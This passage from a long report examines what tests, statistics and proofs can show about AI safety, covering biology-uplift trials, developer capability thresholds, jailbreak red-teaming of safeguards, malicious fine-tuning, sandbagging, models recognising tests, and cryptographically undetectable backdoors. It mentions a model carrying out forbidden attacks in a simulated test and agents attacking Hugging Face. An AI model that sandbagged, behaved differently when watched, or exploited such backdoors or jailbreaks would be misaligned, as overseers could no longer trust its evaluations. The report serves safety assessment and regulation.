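| 5% | None | 1 point | 5,874 |

The second row is the most troubling for developers, because current models probably do give some help. Even if a system's true uplift were well below the limit, its developer would need a trial of more than 1,500 people to prove it.

By the same approximation, a harmless system would pass a trial the size of the one in Cambridge only about 40% of the time. The actual Cambridge results are borderline. The simplest formula puts the upper limit on uplift for the core tasks at 4.9 percentage points, which would pass, but Newcombe's method, which works better for small numbers, gives about 5.4, which would fail. If one more student in the AI group had succeeded, the system would have failed by either method, and a guarantee should not depend on so small a difference.

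A margin of five percentage points is also generous. If 5% of novices succeed without the system, that margin would allow the system to double the number who succeed. A regulator worried about pandemics might prefer a margin of one point, but that would require a trial with nearly 12,000 people in laboratories, which is hardly practical. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A regulator could let one trial cover later models that are no more capable, but it would need another way to compare their capabilities.

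### What "threshold not crossed" asserts

Developers sort models by capability thresholds without waiting for such trials. Under what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls "if-then commitments," a developer must hold back a model that reaches a threshold if the developer lacks the protections that threshold requires.

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two main thresholds for biology, a lower one for known weapons and an upper one mainly for new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, by giving novices meaningful help to create known severe threats. It reaches Anthropic's, CB-1, by giving significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The upper thresholds are OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2. A model would cross CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise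 have to recruit.

OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. Neither company claims to have proved that its model would help a novice succeed. OpenAI calls the designation for Astra precautionary and says laboratory studies might change it, while Anthropic writes that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. These designations mean that the developer could not rule the ability out, so it can no longer guarantee that its model is unable to help a novice and has to rely on refusals and controls.

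Both companies judge that their models have not crossed the upper threshold. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of biological prediction based on unpublished experimental data, and the model fell short on all of them. On one, which concerned a harmless virus used in gene therapy, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set these test thresholds provisionally, with help from outside experts, and expects to revise them. Astra would have passed the gene therapy test if the threshold had been 0.500. The result supports the claim that the model is not outstanding at these tasks, but it does not establish that danger begins at 0.600.

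Anthropic relied more on expert opinion. It judged that Mythos 5 was weak at producing original ideas, went along with flawed plans, and misjudged how errors add up over a long project. It called the verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, and may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

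A model can therefore give a lot of help without crossing the threshold. For CB-2, "threshold not crossed" means that the developer, after its tests, believes the model cannot generally replace the rarest experts. It is not an estimate of the probability of misuse. Anthropic rates the overall risk of a catastrophe with new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

Later models have kept the same classification. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July 2026, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In each case, the company that wants to sell the model also decides how to classify it. A regulator relying on these classifications would need to see the evidence behind them, especially when a model is close to the CB-2 threshold.

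### Testing the safeguards

Once a developer has to assume that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the guarantee depends on whether users can get that help from the finished product. The first safeguard is training the model to refuse. OpenAI tests Astra's refusals by having other models write jailbreaks. Half of these come from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's safety training, because Astra might have learned to resist only one attacker's style.

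OpenAI also tests Astra with attackers that adapt to its answers over a long conversation. OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if every attempt within a given budget fails. This is a much stricter measure than an average refusal rate. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

A second safeguard is a classifier that screens requests and answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. Fable 5 has additional classifiers for advanced biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one goes to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic admits that it put broad coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner,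 so some legitimate researchers will get the weaker model too. It is setting up a programme to give vetted users the model's full abilities.

Machine-written attacks may miss what a determined person would find, so companies also pay people to try to break their safeguards. The main goal is to find a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly every dangerous question, because someone building a weapon would need many answers. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get a demonstration system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on a later version, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), without getting detailed answers to all eight questions. That version blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic,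 counting both correct and mistaken blocks.

The attackers in the illustrative claims above, ten specialists working full-time for three months, would spend about 5,000 hours, roughly three times as long. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025 also measured how long attacks took. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but seven hours is still less than a working day, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

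OpenAI argues that a single leaked answer matters less than it seems, because a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored help over many stages and would run into refusals, blocks and account bans. That argument is reasonable for a novice but less reassuring for an expert who lacks one piece of information, and these safeguards give no protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. Anthropic believes that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

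### Models with public weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model without the developer's classifiers, and train it to stop refusing requests. A test is therefore useful only if it measures what the model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it a web browser, which they call malicious fine-tuning. According to the abstract, the resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below High.

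This is the right kind of evidence for an open model, because the testers did what an attacker would do and had the developer's skill and equipment. But a model weaker than o3 may still give some help, and o3 was among the models that the novices in Cambridge used. The test also covers only the methods available in 2025, and the weights will remain in circulation as training methods and tools improve. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method from outside the company, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was wise.

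Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed texts related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Refusal training is far easier to undo. Filtering therefore gives the developer of an open model something it can promise, because the claim is about the knowledge the model contains rather than how it behaves.

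O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so a user who had the right documents could get help understanding them. The models they tested were also small by current standards. A larger one might reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, which no developer would want to remove completely.

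OpenAI's test is less reassuring now than when it was run. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. OpenAI released the first closed model that it treated as High in July 2025. If the gap in biology is similar, open models caught up with that model between November 2025 and February 2026. This is an inference from a different field, and a developer could test it by repeating the malicious fine-tuning on a current open model. If the inference is correct, the modest uplift in the Cambridge trial now also applies to open models, which a company cannot withdraw or put behind a filter.

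In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian site ERR Novaator, Russell warns that within about a year open models could become so capable that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He thinks that because nobody can stop software from spreading, the only remedy is for chipmakers to build in a lock that prevents dangerous systems from running. Such a lock would not affect chips already in use, and its makers would still need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous model.

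## What a clean test result proves

If an agent never copies itself in 1,000 test tasks that each give it the opportunity, the tester can calculate an upper limit on how often it would do so on similar tasks. The result cannot prove that the agent never copies itself.

### The rule of three

Call the chance of a failure in one run p, and assume that p is the same in every run and that no run affects another. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the highest failure rate that fits the record is the p that solves

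(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of clean runs. After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is about three in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces 3 with 4.6.

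The 95% means that a system with a true rate above the limit would produce a record this clean less than one time in 20. If testers examined 20 systems whose true rates were all exactly at the limit, they would clear one of them on average. People often misread the 95% as the chance that the true rate is below the limit.

A single failure raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, which may still be acceptable. But if the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the earlier runs tested a different model, so the count of runs starts again from zero.

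*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a rate by the expected number of queries to get a number of incidents. The table does the same for a product that customers run a billion times a year.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
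| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 every 10 million years |

The last row shows the illustrative self-replication claim, which allowed a one in 10 million chance of a violation across all customers in a year. Spread over a billion runs, that is one in 10¹⁶ per run, so by the rule of three a developer would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ clean runs to support the claim. Testing would take about 950 years at a million runs a second and cost $300 trillion at one cent a run.

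The break-in claim is far easier to test. The claimed rate is fewer than one break-in per 10 million hours of agent work, so the developer needs 30 million test hours without a break-in. Ten thousand copies running at once would take about four months, which is expensive but possible, at least for ordinary use.

### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic problem when computers began to fly aircraft. For the most critical systems, the usual target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a tester could conclude from a long run without failure in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

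They used Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the results. For a tester who starts with no idea of the rate, the chance that a program that has run cleanly for t₀ hours will run cleanly for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 91% chance of running cleanly for the next 100 hours but only an even chance for the next 1,000. To get even odds of a billion clean hours, the tester must first observe a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. A tester who starts out confident needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester who wants even odds of a million clean hours after testing for 1,000 essentially has to believe before testing begins that the program will run cleanly for a million.

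Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. The one exception they found is a system that can be tested much faster than it is used. If it receives only one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing are enough. This helps little with AI agents, because a long task usually takes about as long in a test as in use.

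Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

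A developer's record of safe products does not guarantee that its next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe releases, the eleventh has a 92% chance of being safe. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far higher than one in 10 million. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but AI developers release a new model because it can do more.

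A developer also cannot multiply the failure rates of a model and its monitor without showing that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Because some inputs are hard for everyone, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot confirm independence for very reliable systems. If two programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence could believe the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

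### What those engineers would accept instead

Neither pair of researchers concluded that computers should stay out of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini wanted designers to demand less of complex software. A plant can have a separate, simple safety mechanism that works even if the main computer fails, so nobody has to believe that the computer's failure rate is one in a billion. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, assessors were never to rate safety-critical software as having less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. Littlewood and Strigini also favoured simple designs, small changes to trusted products, and mathematical proof for small, well-understood problems, though they thought no such problems yet existed.

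The safety margins used in other kinds of engineering probably don't carry over to software. A bridge that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load, because more weight means more strain. Software has no such scale. It can handle a million difficult inputs and fail on an easy one, because unusual combinations of events trigger its failures.

Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither "very appealing". Regulators could lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or they could give up measuring reliability by experiment and rely on other reasoning. Aviation regulators took the second course, keeping the strict target but certifying software on evidence of good practice, because they knew of no way to measure its failure rate with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini objected that evidence of good practice falls far short of showing that a product meets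 the target.

Computers have since become much cheaper, and testers can simulate very long periods of use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that with enough test runs, the main doubt shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including the part that decides which results count as failures. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code is very different from air traffic control.

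A large AI model does poorly on nearly all these counts. It has billions of parameters, nobody specified its behaviour in detail, and people expect it to do new things. A developer can still add a separate safety mechanism, such as a network control that stops large transfers of data, and test it on its own.

### When attackers choose the inputs

The rule of three relies on test runs being a random sample of the runs that will happen in use. That assumption is reasonable when customers use an office assistant for ordinary work, but not when attackers search for jailbreaks and reuse the ones that work.

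How much a clean result proves about attacks depends on whether the testers searched better than an attacker would. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think testers could do this in principle, but only if they find and fix every route that a malicious person could exploit. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a government's specialists, whose abilities are secret. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, attackers also have the same access as the testers.

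Testers who report a clean result against attackers should state what access they had and how much effort they made. A failure rate per attempt would not be meaningful, because a skilled attacker's hundredth attempt builds on the previous 99.

### When use differs from the test

Even without attackers, real use may differ from the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict one from the other. If tests cover only the kinds of work that make up 99% of customers' use, no number of clean runs is evidence about the remaining 1%. A system that always failed on that work could pass every test and still have an overall failure rate of one in 100.

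Most safety tests also put each question to a model only once or a few times, while users can ask again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one answer using a setting that picks the most probable word at every step, then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

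| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so its errors could inflate these results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the same judge flagged Olmo on only 17.9% of requests, so errors probably explain a small part of Llama's 74%, unless Llama's refusals are unusually easy to mistake for harmful answers. The models are also small and have weaker safeguards than current commercial products. These percentages may not apply to larger products, but one clean answer to a question still does not rule out a bad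 one later.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A thousand runs of one scenario are therefore much weaker evidence than one run each of a thousand scenarios. Runs can also fail together for the same reason, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, and a tester who treats them as independent will set the upper limit on the failure rate too low.

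The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* calculates its results under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers where the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer could lower its reported failure rate by changing the definition after seeing the results, which is a good reason to set the definition before testing.

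### When the product changes

Developers keep changing products after testing them. They connect new tools, train the model further and let agents work for longer. Each change makes the test result weaker evidence about the system in use.

Longer runs have the most predictable effect on the failure rate. If an agent has the same small chance of failing at every step, it is about 100 times as likely to fail in a 1,000-step task as in a ten-step one. A developer who tested ten-step tasks would therefore have to divide the failure rate permitted for 1,000-step tasks by 100. The true effect could be larger, because an agent late in a long task may have collected passwords or notes that let it do things it could not have done at the start.

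Nobody can calculate the effects of new tools or further training in this way. A model without internet access may have committed no break-ins because it had nothing to break into. The illustrative claims therefore lapsed whenever the developer changed any part of the system. In practice, a regulator would probably have to allow small changes without a full retest, and would need some evidence that a change is small.

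### When testers miss what a model can do

To claim that a system *cannot* do something, a developer has to assume that testers brought out its full ability. This work is called elicitation, and its results can change abruptly. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw on a security test called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the model better tools and working methods, without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

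Barnett and Thiergart say that tests establish a lower bound on a model's ability, never an upper bound. If a model takes over a simulated network, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it, and there is no accepted method for telling which. A model may also learn a missing skill during a task, from instructions or examples it comes across, so failing one step is weak evidence that it will always fail there.

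The argument that a clean test result cannot rule out a hidden ability is strongest for difficult skills that depend on good tools, but it goes too far if taken literally. A model with no knowledge of chemistry will not design a nerve agent, however cleverly someone prompts it. Repeated failure by skilled testers who can retrain the model also makes a hidden ability less likely, though testers have no way to calculate how much less likely.

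An experienced tester can also reach more than one result for the same model. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and did not consider them robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

### When a model recognises the test

The difficulties so far do not depend on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, a clean record is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. More runs do not help, because the rule of three would then bound the failure rate only under test conditions.

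In an OpenAI experiment from September 2025, the measured rate at which a model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. If models always revealed this awareness, testers could discard the affected runs. Losing 206 of 1,000 clean runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.30% to 0.38%. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. Discarding the runs in which it grows suspicious would also probably remove the contrived ones, with an unguarded password or an easy escape, that were meant to reveal misconduct.

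A model that recognizes it is being tested isn't necessarily hiding anything. It may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. The AI Security Institute's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra was informative despite this uncertainty, because the model carried out forbidden attacks. A clean result would have been much harder to interpret.

A model could also recognise a test of an ability such as hacking and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer would then choose safeguards that are too weak. Developers can try to counter this by training the model on correct answers, so that it has to show what it can do. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this might work where people can supply the answers, as they can for known software flaws. It fails for skills that no human has, because nobody can write the answers.

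### Estimating rare failures from fewer runs

Several groups have tried to measure failures that are too rare to count, some by extrapolating from the inputs that come closest to failure. A model that answers a question safely once may still answer it badly one time in 100. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each question's chance of producing a bad answer, then study how the highest of these chances grows with the number of questions.

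The researchers convert each chance p into a score, −ln(−ln p), that rises as p rises. They plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of how rare each score is. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory predicts that these points should fall close to a straight line, so the researchers extend that line to the number of questions expected in use.

Jones and colleagues used 900 questions seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst case among 90,000 such questions. Across 19 substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also had a model choose between two actions in scenarios about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere, under up to 90,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by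 0.05 on average. However, picking an answer from a list may not reflect what an agent would do.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million. The method's range and assumptions are more serious limits. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, and going from 1,000 questions to 10¹⁶ runs would span 13. They also assumed that future questions would be of the same kind as the test questions and that attackers would not adapt. The method suits a company that has run a trial with real customers and wants to know what a hundred times as many would encounter.

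Other researchers make the failure more common on purpose and then correct for it, a technique called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, they count that answer as one thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

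In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) go much further by retraining a copy of the model to fail. They checked their estimates on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For the rarest events in their clearest tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used to train the copy. On the smallest model, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated attempts.

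The result is striking because the method estimates rates too low for any company to count directly. But Yang and colleagues tested it only on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and on simple events such as whether certain pieces of text appear. They could not test larger models because checking the estimates takes so much sampling. Each estimate also applies to only one fixed prompt, and someone has to define the event in advance. If the altered model produces one kind of failure but not another, the estimate can be far too low with no outward sign of error.

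*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into stages, so that six stages with a one in ten chance each give a one in a million chance overall. It also proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. Regulators should want this heavier penalty because an underestimate may lead to the release of a dangerous system.

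These methods reduce the number of test runs a developer needs for a stated event under stated conditions, but their results still depend on assumptions about attackers, changed products and models that recognise a test.

### Margins, access and evidence from inside the model

Some developers try to allow for missed ability by adding protections early, when a model shows a milder skill that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart call the gap between the two skills a safety buffer and describe how it can fail. The gap may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two rounds of tests, or both skills may appear at once. Project Naptime shows how large a margin might have to be. The model's score rose fourteenfold, from 5% to 71%, so a developer who had doubled the first result to be safe would still have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

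Test results are more reliable when testers have deeper access to the model. An outside team limited to the public product learns only what ordinary customers can. A team with a version that never refuses, and permission to train it further, can look for abilities that outsiders could not reach. OpenAI ran this kind of test when it deliberately trained its open model to help with biological threats. Testers keep this advantage only while attackers lack the same access. Anyone who stole the model's weights could bring out the same abilities the testers found.

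Testers can also look at a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses that activity to judge whether a half-finished answer is heading towards a failure, and gives more computing time to the answers that look most likely to fail. This improved estimates of rare failures on both small and large models. It suggests that some failures show up in a model's internal activity before they appear in its answer, which would also be useful for monitoring.

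Internal evidence of this kind matters because the limits that Barnett and Thiergart describe apply to tests of behaviour. A reliable internal sign that a model recognises a test, or is holding back, would address a weakness that more test runs cannot fix. So far, researchers mostly find such signs by comparing examples they already have. For example, Angell and colleagues derive their harmful direction from collections of safe and unsafe text. A sign found this way may miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen, so its absence, like a clean result on a behavioural test, does not rule out such a failure.

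### Whether limited evidence is worth having

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests should not be the main way of ensuring safety. They accept that tests can expose dangerous abilities, support policy decisions and, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse. But they reject using tests to show that an autonomous system is safe, because such a system might use abilities the testers never found, and nobody knows how to measure what it would tend to do in a new situation. They also warn that a test after training may come too late.

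Some engineers objected similarly that putting numbers on software reliability invited self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that a calculation may show limited grounds for confidence before release, and that this is "a benefit, not a defect". A regulator who knows that the evidence supports a failure rate of one in a million runs can reject a claim of one in a billion. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk, though he accepts that measurement will not be practical everywhere.

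Both positions can be right, because they concern different uses of the same result. A clean test is good evidence for choosing between two versions of a product or finding the safeguard that needs work, but poor evidence for a promise that a system won't cause a catastrophe. The danger is that a company will use it to support such a promise anyway. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes a remedy that would suit either side. Regulators would require developers to state and justify every assumption behind their tests, and to halt development if they cannot.

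A developer could also match the size of a release to its evidence. By the formula for a tester with no prior knowledge, a system with a million clean runs has a 91% chance of completing the next 100,000 without a failure. The developer could release it to a small group, add those runs to the total if they are clean, and expand by another tenth. Releasing in steps gives an early warning while use is still small, but it doesn't by itself make the system safer, since the chance of completing another million runs without a failure is still only one half. The warning is valuable if the failure is a break-in that victims can repair. It would come too late if the first failure was an engineered pandemic or a copy of the system that nobody can shut down.

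## What can be proved mathematically

A mathematical proof can cover every input a program could receive, including those an attacker would choose, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. In principle, a proof can therefore establish that a system never takes a specified action. Engineers have proved such claims about small programs they designed with proof in mind. Proving anything about large AI models is much harder, although some of the controls around them are simple enough to make proof feasible.

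### How engineers proved a kernel correct

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues use a tiny program to show what it adds to testing. The program divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of the program without revealing an error. But the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1. A person would spot this error quickly, but nobody can be sure of spotting every such error in thousands of lines of code.

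The team verified the seL4 microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the computer's memory and what other programs may do. A microkernel is a kernel cut down to the bare minimum. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and the team proved that about 7,500 of them do exactly what the specification requires.

The team wrote the specification at two levels. The abstract level describes what the kernel does. For example, it may choose any program that is ready to run next. The detailed level describes how the kernel does it, in this case by taking programs in turn according to their priority. The team then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step permitted at the detailed level, and that every detailed step matches one permitted at the abstract level. The proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, so it covers malicious programs as well as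 faulty ones. Software called Isabelle checked the proof, which would fill about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take six. In the last stage they found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use and automated analysis. Changes to the code sometimes required extensive repairs to the proof. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. An AI developer who retrains a model every few weeks would face this problem with each retraining.

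Klein and colleagues write that their verification is "not an absolute guarantee". They assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, some 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. In some versions of the kernel, a later proof covers the machine instructions too, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, which the team had assumed to be correct.

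The proof also covers only what the specification describes. Klein and colleagues did not claim that seL4 was secure for every purpose, because "secure" would need a formal definition, and security depends on the whole system, including the people who use it.

### Why a language model is harder to verify

The most obvious difference is size. The seL4 proof covers 7,500 lines of code, whereas the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 had 175 billion parameters. But size is only part of the problem. The software that runs a language model can be fairly short, and engineers might well be able to verify it. Their proof would show that the computer multiplies the model's weights correctly, but not whether the resulting text contains a working attack on a server.

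The seL4 team also had a readable design to work from. Much of their effort went into proving about 80 invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. One example is that no two objects overlap in memory. The team could state these facts because they had designed the kernel around them, and they rewrote code that was awkward to prove. Nobody designs the weights of a neural network this way, so there is no list of invariants to prove. Stellar Moments reports Russell's suggestion that training "a giant black box" with ten trillion parameters may be the wrong way to build a system that must have guarantees.

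Even with a readable model, developers would still have to specify exactly what to prove. "Overlap in memory" can be defined exactly in terms of addresses, but "help" and "weapon" have no such definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts outside the chatbot. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs from its weights.

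Developers can replace a vague word with something measurable, such as a list of forbidden gene sequences. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people or systems aim at it. A system under pressure to be useful, or a user trying to get around the rule, may find equally dangerous answers that avoid the list. Even a flawless proof that the model never prints a listed sequence could fail to rule out those answers.

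### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever copy itself to another computer. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and copies itself to another computer if and only if P finishes. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

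It is still possible to prove things about some software, as seL4 shows. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right answer about every program. It allows a checker that sometimes answers "cannot tell", and it allows engineers to write a particular program so that a proof is possible. A regulator could therefore require the developer to submit a proof along with the system. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, and a system without one would fail.

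For a language model producing a single answer, the main obstacle to proof is the number of possible inputs, rather than undecidability. The model does a limited amount of calculation on a text of limited length, so a tester could in theory try every input. Russell's example had 10 to the power of 12,000 of them, far too many to test in practice. Rice's theorem is more relevant to agents, which can write new programs and run them indefinitely.

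### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Rice's theorem is about all programs, so it leaves open whether an inspector could do well enough on ordinary neural networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest developer can defeat some inspections completely. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a secret signal. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can later tell a customer how to change the last few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

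One of their methods works on any model. The developer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If small changes to an input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the developer wants. An inspector who can only submit inputs and look at the answers cannot feasibly find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. This rests on the standard assumption that nobody can forge such signatures in a reasonable time.

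An inspector who can read the code and weights might notice a signature check. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor even from such an inspector by tampering only with the random numbers used to start training. Finding it would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. Such tampering is a realistic worry, since a widely used random-number generator turned out to have a backdoor, one of the researchers told IEEE Spectrum (*Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm*).

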